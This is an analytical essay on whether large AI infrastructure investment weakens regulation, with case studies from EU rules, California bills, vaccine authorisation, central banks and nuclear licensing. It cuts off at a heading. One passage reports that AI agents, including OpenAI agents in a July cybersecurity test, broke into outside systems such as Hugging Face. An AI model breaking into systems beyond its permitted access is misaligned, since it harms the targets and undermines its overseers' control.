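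Cancellations show that announcing a large investment does not guarantee approval. They are weaker evidence against sunk-cost pressure, because developers had sunk little money when officials refused. In Memphis, officials approved turbines for a data centre that was already running. Sunk-cost pressure would produce this contrast, but the law could too. A council can refuse to rezone farmland for many reasons, including noise or the wishes of neighbours, while an agency usually has to grant an air permit if the applicant meets the standard.

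### Approving a building and approving an AI system

Apart from OpenAI's restructuring, none of these decisions required an official to consider whether an AI model was dangerous. The Permitting Council describes the Ohio campus as a data centre for training frontier AI, but the lead agency for its federal permits is the Army Corps of Engineers, whose permits concern water and wetlands.

Building approvals can show whether officials favour large investors, but they are a poor guide to how strictly regulators would judge AI models. A model regulator should face less pressure in one respect, because a company whose model was refused could still use the data centre to run an older one or rent it to someone else. Most of the investment would keep its value. A rule that stopped every developer from training more powerful models would threaten far more of the money.

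In one respect, a regulator of AI models may find it harder to refuse approval than a council deciding on a data centre. Neighbours have persuaded councils to reject data centres worth billions. A dangerous model has no similar local group to object to it, while the developer, its investors and its customers would know immediately what they had lost if the regulator refused.

The Southaven lawsuit connects the two kinds of approval. The government argued that the military's use of Grok was a reason not to enforce pollution law against the power plant that supplies it. An official who wanted to withdraw Grok for safety reasons would probably face the same argument. It would be stronger in that case, because switching to another power source would not keep Grok available.

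## Summits, economic dependence and the rules for AI systems

Officials can also help or restrain AI developers by adopting, delaying or dropping a general rule. These decisions are harder to trace to an investment than permits are, because a rule covers many companies and many politicians help decide it.

At a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, governments announced hundreds of billions of euros of AI investment. On the second day, the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, dropped a planned law on harm caused by AI, and in November it proposed delaying much of the AI Act. This looks like a clear example of investment commitments putting pressure on regulators. If the investment caused these changes, we would expect officials to have turned against the rules only after the money was promised, and the biggest investors to have gained the most relief from them.

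### The money promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France. In his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said he had heard the investors' message again that day and governments were usually too slow. He promised to treat data centres and the authorisation of AI products like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a clear timetable, simpler procedures and somebody in charge. This is unusually direct evidence that investors influence what officials promise, but Macron promised faster, simpler procedures and said nothing about accepting more danger.

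The next day Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. About €150 billion was to come from investors working with the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies that included Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that European funds would "top up" the private pledges.

| Pledge | Source of the money | What stood behind it |
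|---|---|---|
| €109 billion for France | Private investors, including up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates | Plans for the years ahead, some of them announced before |
| €150 billion for Europe | More than 20 investment firms | An intention to invest over five years |
| €50 billion for Europe | EU and national governments | At first, money from existing EU programmes |

Almost none of this investment was sunk. The French total included more than €1.2 billion that Amazon had pledged the previous May, according to a list by Reuters. In January 2026, France's digital ministry reported in *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) that data centre developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts of power and had secured sites and grid commitments for 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth. When *Communications of the ACM* asked EU officials about progress in finding contributors to InvestAI, they declined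 to discuss it.

The €150 billion was also conditional. Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe* presents the sum as available "When Europe succeeds in creating" a competition-driven framework for AI. Like SpaceX with its unbuilt campuses, these investors could still go elsewhere, so any pressure on the Commission came from the hope of investment.

The summit's declaration, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), did little to restrain developers. It is a non-binding text about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, whereas the first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on dangers. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the draft did not build on earlier safety commitments. The United States and Britain refused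 to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while Britain said the text was too weak on national security and offered too little practical clarity on governance.

### The liability directive

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people who sued over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some circumstances, they would also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise.

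On 11 February 2025, the day of the InvestAI launch, the Commission listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission added the directive to the list only in the final version of its annual work programme. The official reason was "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

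EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave members of the European Parliament a fuller explanation in April. She said that each country would have implemented the directive differently, and that the EU should put the AI Act into practice before proposing more rules (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that a Commission official told another committee in February that the main reason for withdrawing the proposal was its difficulty. The directive's supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from technology companies for simpler rules.

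None of the officials cited the new investment, though few would admit to weakening victims' rights in exchange for a data centre. But opposition to the directive predated the pledges. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was handling the directive for Parliament's internal market committee, called it "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also judges that the directive's prospects were poor before the summit.

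The claim of deadlock was also incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, records that Poland, which then chaired the meetings of national governments, wanted to keep working on it. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, also wanted to continue. If something persuaded the Commission to stop trying that week, American pressure is at least as plausible a cause as the investment. DW reported that Vance said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

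### The delay to the AI Act

The high-risk part of the AI Act covers systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their developers must manage risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

In July 2025 more than 45 business leaders, organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, which had helped announce the €150 billion, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the separate duties on general-purpose models. They argued that a delay would send "innovators and investors around the world a strong signal", according to Silicon Canals. The Commission declined to consider a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

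The European Commission changed course in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law has since July 2026 set 2 December 2027 as the start of most high-risk duties and 2 August 2028 as the start for AI in regulated products. Companies had asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second.

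The investors' role is easier to see here than in the withdrawal of the liability directive, because the group that announced the money also asked for the delay. But the Commission had given another reason for a delay before the group wrote. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) notes that in June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools for complying were not ready in time. By November the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards on how companies should meet the high-risk duties.

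The relief in the Omnibus does not closely match the size of companies' investments. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall on the developers with the most money at stake, had started in August 2025 and stayed in force. The Omnibus helped a much wider group, including small companies that sell hiring software and have no data centres. It also made one part of the Act stricter by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

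Critics of Europe's digital rules were influential before the Paris summit. In September 2024 a report on competitiveness, which von der Leyen had commissioned from former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi, criticised the burden of EU technology regulation. In Paris she defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for Europe and immediately afterwards promised to cut red tape (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). The Commission hoped from the start that cutting red tape would attract investment, but it did not need a particular investment pledge to adopt this programme.

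### Were the rules ready?

The best defence of the delay is that enforcing an unfinished rule can cost companies money without making anyone safer. Suppose a hospital supplier must prove in August that its software is accurate enough, but the standard defining "accurate enough" will not appear until the following spring. The supplier can guess and perhaps have to redo the work, or it can withdraw the product. A large company can afford to guess, so enforcing the rules on time might have favoured the companies that people fear will capture regulators.

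This defence justifies waiting for the standards, but the final law goes slightly further. The Commission had proposed that the duties start a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers made those the only start dates, so companies will keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. The fixed dates do help safety, since nobody can postpone the duties by slowing down the standards.

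That risk is real, because companies help to write the standards. The economists Gersbach and Glazer showed that firms can defeat a rule by being unready when it is due to take effect. One expert whom researchers interviewed in 2024 suspected some companies of intentionally delaying or disrupting the bodies that write AI standards. This is only one person's suspicion, and writing dozens of standards for a new technology would probably have taken longer than planned anyway.

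The liability directive also had defects. Verfassungsblog points out that it left basic questions, such as what counts as fault, to national law, and that its vague tests would have made uniform results unlikely. Its recitals suggested that it might not apply where a person made the final decision on an AI system's advice, which is how many systems cause harm. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, thought existing product liability and national law gave consumers enough ways to claim. Verfassungsblog disagrees, because the revised product liability law covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. The blog concludes that withdrawing the directive hurt victims more than it affected businesses.

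### New Delhi and Sacramento

The same test gives a similar result for the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Reliance promised about $110 billion for AI infrastructure over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. The summit's declaration was voluntary and focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. The United States endorsed it, after refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit.

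India had chosen a light approach before those pledges. Its *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 relied on existing laws and stated that a separate AI law was not yet needed, and a draft from January 2025 took a similar approach. Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in India a few weeks before the final guidelines, so investment may have reinforced the policy but is very unlikely to have prompted it. India also tightened one rule during the summit. From 20 February 2026, online platforms had to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36.

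California's Senate Bill 1047, an earlier case, directly concerned frontier models and covered those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

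Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was considering the state's economy. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill.

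A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which also applies only to models above a threshold of computing power, so his objection to singling out the largest models had apparently not been decisive. The new law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it burdens them less than the earlier bill would have because it drops the shutdown and audit requirements.

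The veto is therefore reasonable evidence that a governor may resist costly duties on an important local industry, but poor evidence of sunk-cost pressure. Most of the money now committed to data centres came after the September 2024 veto, and California feared losing companies and staff that could move to another state. Newsom also signed a frontier AI law in 2025, though he should have been less willing to do so than in 2024 if growing investment steadily weakened rules.

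### Too big to fail

A company is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it. This is a soft budget constraint on a national scale. A related worry for AI regulation is that officials may be lenient with a company, or with the whole industry, to avoid having to choose between a rescue and a crash.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. She soon said that OpenAI was not asking for one, and chief executive Sam Altman also rejected the idea. David Sacks, who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other companies would replace any developer that failed.

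Later that month Sacks, who had refused to protect one company, argued that the country needed the AI boom as a whole to continue. Citing a report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, he wrote: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Sacks's warning is consistent with that order, but the administration had already backed a ban on state AI rules in the summer, so the fear of recession was at most an additional reason.

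Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI benefits more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout. The impression reassures lenders and gives politicians a reason to keep permits, copyright rules and other policies favourable. Leicht attributes it to the stock market's dependence on technology shares, OpenAI's deals with many companies and governments, and the growing value of AI. On this view, Friar made a mistake by saying openly what worked better as a hint, because her statement forced the White House to rule out a rescue.

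Leicht doubts that a rescue would happen, partly for reasons that also apply to regulators:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. The American carmakers had huge workforces in 2008 and 2009, and Lockheed made weapons in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which is not a contested state. Its strategic value would also look doubtful if a crash had just shown that demand for AI was weaker than promised.
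- Much of the money is in orders for chips and buildings that do not exist yet, and other companies could use the data centres that do. A failed car factory is much harder to reuse.
- AI is unpopular, so a politician who rescued its developers would pay for it with voters.

The second point matters most for safety decisions, but it assumes that demand for computing power continues. If governments stopped all developers from training larger models, many owners would try to rent out the same kind of chips at once.

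### How much of the economy is at stake

Some figures make the American economy look far more dependent on AI than others do. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he estimates that building data centres has so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 0.3%.

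The two figures measure different things. Suppose an economy of 100 grows to 102, and AI investment rises by 1. That increase accounts for half of the growth but only about 1% of the economy. If 0.7 of it pays for imported chips and servers, the net addition to GDP is only 0.3, because statisticians subtract imports, which are not part of domestic production. Furman's first figure also covered all kinds of computing equipment and software, and did not account for what people would have bought instead.

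Three-tenths of a percent of American GDP is roughly $95 billion a year. Rising share prices during the boom have also made households richer and more willing to spend, and Furman puts the combined effect at about 0.6%. The US economy shrank by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so losing the whole gain would reduce output by about a seventh as much. That would be painful, but would not usually cause a recession by itself in an economy growing by 2% a year.

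Sacks's warning could still come true if a crash spread. Falling shares might frighten consumers, and losses on data-centre loans might make lenders cut credit to other borrowers, as mortgage losses did in 2008. Furman's estimate measures only what the boom has added, but a panic can destroy more than that. Officials may also respond to the larger figures, whether or not they are the right ones.

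Refusing a single model would put far less than 0.6% of GDP at risk, since the data centres could keep running older ones.

### Studies of industry influence

Researchers have also tried to study the industry's influence directly. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a table of ways companies can influence policy, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently.

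Experts named agenda-setting (influencing what officials regard as the problem) in 15 of the interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and few expected strict rules that kept out competitors. Yet most did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that time.

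These numbers reflect what informed people noticed, and the table of suggestions may have affected their answers. Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies can also influence legislators by investing in their home districts, and that the interviews did not cover this. The interviews took place a year before the Stargate announcement, so experts might answer differently today.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that enable capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and exaggerating what a technology can do. The researchers searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from their own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The average rose from about two instances per article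 around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit.

The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. The coding also required judgment. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on.

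Some of the mechanisms would count as capture even where nobody had influenced anybody. One is a government "adopting industry framing", so the count could include a minister who sincerely believed that a rule was badly written. Others concern companies breaking copyright or privacy law, which is a different problem from a regulator giving in to pressure. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

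Neither study isolates the effect of sunk investment. The closest mechanism in the second study is "economic coercion of government", which the researchers limited to explicit threats. A half-built data centre puts pressure on officials without anyone making a threat, so this method would usually miss that pressure.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one channel of influence, public comments. It used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, but companies can also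 make their case in private meetings.

To study the effect of sunk investment, researchers could follow legislators' votes on AI rules before and after construction began in their districts, and compare them with the votes of legislators whose districts had only an announced project. If both groups changed their votes by the same amount, the promise of investment would be enough to explain the change.

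### A warning about future dependence

The effect could also grow with time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes 15 pathways by which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later decided that they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of the pathways are technical, such as chips spreading to places where nobody can track them, or better algorithms that let people train dangerous models on small computers.

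Two of the pathways concern economic and political dependence. As companies, armies and households come to rely on AI, the immediate losses from restraint will become more visible, even if the danger of continuing is greater. Investors are also building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so a halt to development would disappoint them even if existing models kept running. The developers will have more money for lobbying. Barnett thinks that a government could reverse the companies' influence, but that society's dependence would be difficult to undo.

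This argument is about what may happen, and the paper does not measure how much harder restraint has become. Barnett also mentions forces that favor restraint, such as anger over lost jobs. He suggests that any future agreement should let people keep using existing models. That would protect hospitals and businesses that depend on them, but not investors whose returns depend on the next generation of models.

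### Rules adopted during the boom

Several governments expanded their AI rules as investment grew, which suggests that investment does not reliably weaken regulation. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. California adopted its frontier AI law that September, and New York adopted a similar one in December. Large technology companies had lobbied for a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

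Most of these rules require developers to plan, publish and report. They seldom let an official stop a model before release, so they do not test whether a government would refuse something investors badly wanted. They are evidence, though, that legislators were willing to annoy the industry during an investment boom.

Federal officials also became more cautious in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a federal AI task force, and in early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. By then the companies had committed far more money than when Sacks warned of recession a year earlier, so growing investment cannot explain the change.

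By early December, the shift had produced few constraints apart from a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The incidents may have changed his public statements more than his willingness to impose requirements.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test that July had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). California has more to lose from a dispute with OpenAI than almost any other government, and a year earlier its attorney general had obtained the company's promise to stay in the state.

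The suit shows that a government can confront a company in which investors have sunk tens of billions of dollars. But the state acted after an attack that OpenAI called a "warning shot", and it had a known victim and a record of what the agents had done. An official deciding whether to block a model's release would have only test results and forecasts to weigh against the investment.

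## Pre-commitment devices tried in other fields

Officials might find it easier to refuse a finished product if somebody had fixed the standard before anyone built it. In the experiments described earlier, people spent less on a failing choice when they had first set a minimum target, but nobody was pressing them to lower it. A pre-commitment device has to survive that kind of pressure. It is more likely to do so if it meets four conditions:

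- Someone sets the rule before the result is known.
- The rule is specific enough for outsiders to check whether officials have followed it.
- Undoing it is costly, for instance because it takes a public vote or destroys trust.
- The people with the power to undo it gain little by doing so.

Outsiders can check a number that officials published in advance much more easily than whether nuclear officials ignored the money already spent on a reactor.

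### Vaccines bought before approval

In July 2020 the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion, before anyone knew whether it worked. The government would pay only if the FDA authorised the vaccine, so Pfizer was risking its own money on development and factories. With Moderna, the government also paid for much of the development, and it could not recover that money whatever the FDA decided. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November.

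The FDA published its efficacy standard for COVID-19 vaccines in June 2020, before Pfizer's main trial began enrolling people on 27 July. Efficacy is the share of cases that a vaccine prevents, so it is 50% if 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 50 in a vaccinated group of the same size. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) restates the standard, which required an efficacy estimate of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. The second requirement guards against a lucky result in a small sample.

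Pfizer designed its trial to meet this standard. It planned several early looks at the data and required higher efficacy at the earliest, according to Science magazine. After 32 cases of Covid-19, the vaccine would need an efficacy of 76.9%, so no more than six of the 32 could be in the vaccinated group. After 120 cases, 58.8% would be enough.

The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to be followed for two months or more after their last dose. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, explained that the feared complications, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, tend to appear within about six weeks to two months (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). This requirement made authorisation before the election very unlikely.

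### The dispute over two months

The most detailed account of what followed is a 2022 report by the Democratic majority of a House committee, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which interviewed the FDA's commissioner at the time, Stephen Hahn:

1. In the summer of 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers informally about the two-month requirement while they were designing their trials.
2. In September it sent the formal guidance to the health department and the White House for approval. Officials there objected to the two months.
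3. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.
4. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. It told the White House but did not ask permission. Chief of staff Mark Meadows called Hahn later that day to say that the White House now approved the formal guidance.

A White House official told AP that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement. Meadows also complained that the requirement would change the rules mid-trial, according to Latin Post's *FDA Releases New COVID-19 Vaccine Guidelines Opposed by White House* (2020). But the companies already knew about it, and nobody had yet seen whether Pfizer's vaccine worked. His complaint would be serious if the FDA had added a hurdle after seeing the results.

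The published guidance was not legally binding, even on the FDA, but publicity made it hard to weaken. Hahn said he resisted changes because the press would report them and the public would trust the vaccines less. The companies had a similar reason to support the standard, since a vaccine that people refuse to take is worth little to its maker. Mezher reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb predicted the companies would follow the guidance because they needed the public to see the FDA endorse their products.

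In September the heads of nine vaccine makers had pledged to seek approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The text, in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, refers to trials that meet the requirements of expert regulators, so the companies could have applied under a weaker standard if the FDA had lowered its own. Moderna made a more specific promise to wait until at least late November before applying, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines, FDA releases* (2020). Penn LDI's *Five LDI Senior Fellows Among 65 Top Health Experts* describes a letter that urged Pfizer to wait just as long and warned that applying early would "severely erode public trust".

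### What the wait cost

In *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla*, published on 16 October, Bourla wrote that Pfizer might know by the end of the month whether its vaccine worked, but would not have the safety data until the third week of November. Pfizer then dropped its planned first look at the data, after 32 cases, because the FDA had strongly recommended waiting for more. Confirming 32 cases before the FDA approved this change would have obliged Pfizer to report the results, so it left nasal swabs untested until the approval came on 3 November. *Science* found no evidence that the US presidential election influenced this decision.

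Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, and applied for authorisation on 20 November. The safety requirement therefore delayed the application by at most eleven days after the result. The total delay may have been longer, because without the requirement Pfizer might have kept its original plan and applied before the election.

The journalist Brendan Borrell, excerpted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), estimated that the vaccines were delayed by two to three weeks at most. He was answering a claim that the delay killed 100,000 people, which assumed it lasted six to eight weeks. Borrell noted that about 5,000 nursing-home residents were dying of Covid-19 each week in early December. If earlier vaccination had prevented all of these deaths for two to three weeks, it would have saved 10,000–15,000 residents.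 The true number is probably much lower, because few doses were ready and protection takes time to develop. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Pfizer was more than a month behind its delivery schedule. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022), Borrell concluded that the human toll of the delay remains unknown.

### Did the criteria work, or did the vaccines simply pass?

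Pfizer's vaccine was 95% effective in the trial, and participants had a median of two months' follow-up by the time the company applied, according to RAPS's *Pfizer, Moderna COVID vaccines set for imminent EUA*. The case therefore reveals little about whether regulators would have held to the 50% threshold. A vaccine that was 45% effective, with millions of doses in storage and no better alternative, would have been a real test.

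The German company CureVac came close to providing a test case. Its vaccine was 48% effective in a large trial in 2021, after the European Commission had paid about €450 million in advance. CureVac withdrew its European application that October. Better vaccines were on sale by then, so nobody had to choose between a weak vaccine and none. CureVac never applied to the FDA.

The two-month requirement was tested when it conflicted with what the president wanted, but the FDA kept it and Pfizer waited. The agency had been less firm in August 2020 over convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Government scientists thought the evidence of benefit was too weak, while Trump accused the FDA of stalling. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, and Hahn later apologised for overstating the data.

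The comparison suggests that a published standard helped, since the same president was pressuring the same commissioner both times. But the FDA had good reason to be stricter with vaccines, which go to millions of healthy people, than with a treatment for the seriously ill. The agency could also sometimes say no without a pre-commitment device. That summer it refused to reauthorise the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, despite heavy White House pressure and without a comparable numerical threshold.

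The criteria did not protect Hahn from personal pressure. On 11 December, when the FDA had already decided to authorise Pfizer's vaccine, Meadows reportedly told him to authorise it that day or resign. The FDA authorised it that day. The pressure could have changed the timing by a few days at most, but it might have mattered much more if the FDA had still been deciding.

The criteria also didn't cover later decisions. In 2021 the Biden White House pressed for booster shots when evidence of their benefit was limited, and two senior FDA vaccine officials resigned, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. The two officials, Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, had defended the two-month requirement the previous autumn in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020).

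The vaccine criteria are good evidence that a clear public standard can withstand several weeks of political pressure. They are weaker evidence that one can withstand pressure from sunk investment, because the pressure in this case came mainly from an election and a pandemic, and the government owed Pfizer nothing if the FDA refused to authorize the vaccine.

### Independent central banks

A government can also hand the decision to someone with less reason to give in, rather than fix a rule. Central banks are the best-studied example. Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper, which introduced the floodplain problem, also discussed inflation. Unexpectedly high inflation can raise employment for a while, so a government that has promised low inflation is tempted to break its promise. Workers and companies foresee this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with high inflation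 and no extra jobs.

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simple version of the model, the banker tries to minimise

π² + λ(y − k)²,

where π is inflation, y is output compared with its normal level, k is the extra output politicians would like, and λ is the weight the banker gives to output. Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected, and a bad shock of size s lowers it. Once people have learned what to expect, average inflation is λk, and a shock reduces output by s/(1 + λ).

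Suppose k is 4 and the public's λ is 1. A banker who shares the public's priorities produces average inflation of 4%, and a shock of 2 lowers output by 1. A stricter banker, with a λ of 0.25, cuts average inflation to 1%, but the same shock lowers output by 1.6. Rogoff concluded that the best banker is stricter than the public but still cares about output.

Evidence from rich countries initially looked like strong support for central bank independence. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 of these countries, using data from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without harming either.

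But central bank independence may not have caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with powerful opponents of inflation, especially banks, tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries. Britain offers more direct evidence. After the government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, bond prices implied that investors soon expected lower long-run inflation. This shows that investors believed in the arrangement, but it doesn't measure how much the arrangement later reduced inflation.

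Legal independence also offers little protection if a government can dismiss the people in charge. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, although high energy prices contributed.

### Why safety is harder to delegate

In *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, Levine and Rickman (2003) apply Rogoff's idea to the hold-up problem. They suggest that governments can commit to a type of regulator more easily than to a policy, because a candidate's record is visible before the appointment. Like Blackmon and Zeckhauser, they favour a regulator who is sympathetic to the industry, but in their model appointing one can also lead to too much investment.

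Protecting the public would require the opposite kind of regulator. In the earlier example, a finished plant yields 12 and has an expected harm of 7, so an ordinary official approves it. A regulator who counts harm double weighs 12 against 14 and refuses. Investors who know this will not build the plant. But as with Rogoff's banker, the strictness that prevents this mistake causes others. The same regulator would also turn away a plant with the same yield and harm that cost only 2 to build, although it would leave society better off by 3.

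Such a regulator's performance is also hard to judge. Statistical agencies publish inflation every month, so anyone can compare it with the central bank's target, but safety has no equivalent figure. The NRC, for instance, aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors were right at that limit, we would expect one such accident about every 105 years. A decade without one would be weak evidence that the NRC had not become too lenient, because even at five times that risk, the chance of no accident would be about 62%.

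A safety regulator finds it hard to build a reputation that would protect it from politicians, because the companies it delays can count their losses while nobody can identify the people it saved. Delegation works better when the government can define a measurable task, as the FDA did with vaccine efficacy.

### Nuclear licences settled before construction

The NRC created the combined licence in 1989, and Congress confirmed it in law in 1992. It merges the two steps that Fermi 1 and Byron went through:

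1. The NRC reviews the final design and the site, and opponents can demand a hearing.
2. It grants one licence to build and operate the plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass.
3. The company builds the plant and reports the results.
4. The NRC checks that the plant has met every criterion before the company may load fuel. Opponents can get another hearing only by showing that the plant has probably failed one of them.

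Before a nuclear plant is built, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a combined license that approves the design and site and sets the tests the finished plant must pass. This removes much of the pressure of sunk investment, because the NRC makes the hardest judgments before construction, when a refusal wastes less money. It also protects the company, because officials can no longer reopen settled questions after it has spent the money. However, the NRC must still refuse to let a finished plant run if the plant fails one of these tests.

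In early 2012 the NRC granted combined licences for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Both projects ran far over budget, and Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Summer's owners abandoned their reactors that July after spending about $9 billion. Georgia's utility regulators let Vogtle continue, and its reactors opened in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion in total, up from an original estimate of about $14 billion.

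The licences neither caused nor prevented these overruns. They settled the safety questions early but left the economic ones open, and the pressure to finish fell on utility regulators and the owners. The two states made opposite choices, so heavy spending did not determine the outcome.

The final checks also required repairs at Vogtle, where NRC inspectors found in 2021 that workers had not properly separated the cables of some safety systems at the first reactor. The NRC allowed the reactor to load fuel in August 2022, after the company had reported that it met all 398 remaining criteria. Engineers can fix misplaced cables, however, and no finished American plant with a combined licence has yet failed a criterion because of a fault that they could not fix.

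### Closing military bases

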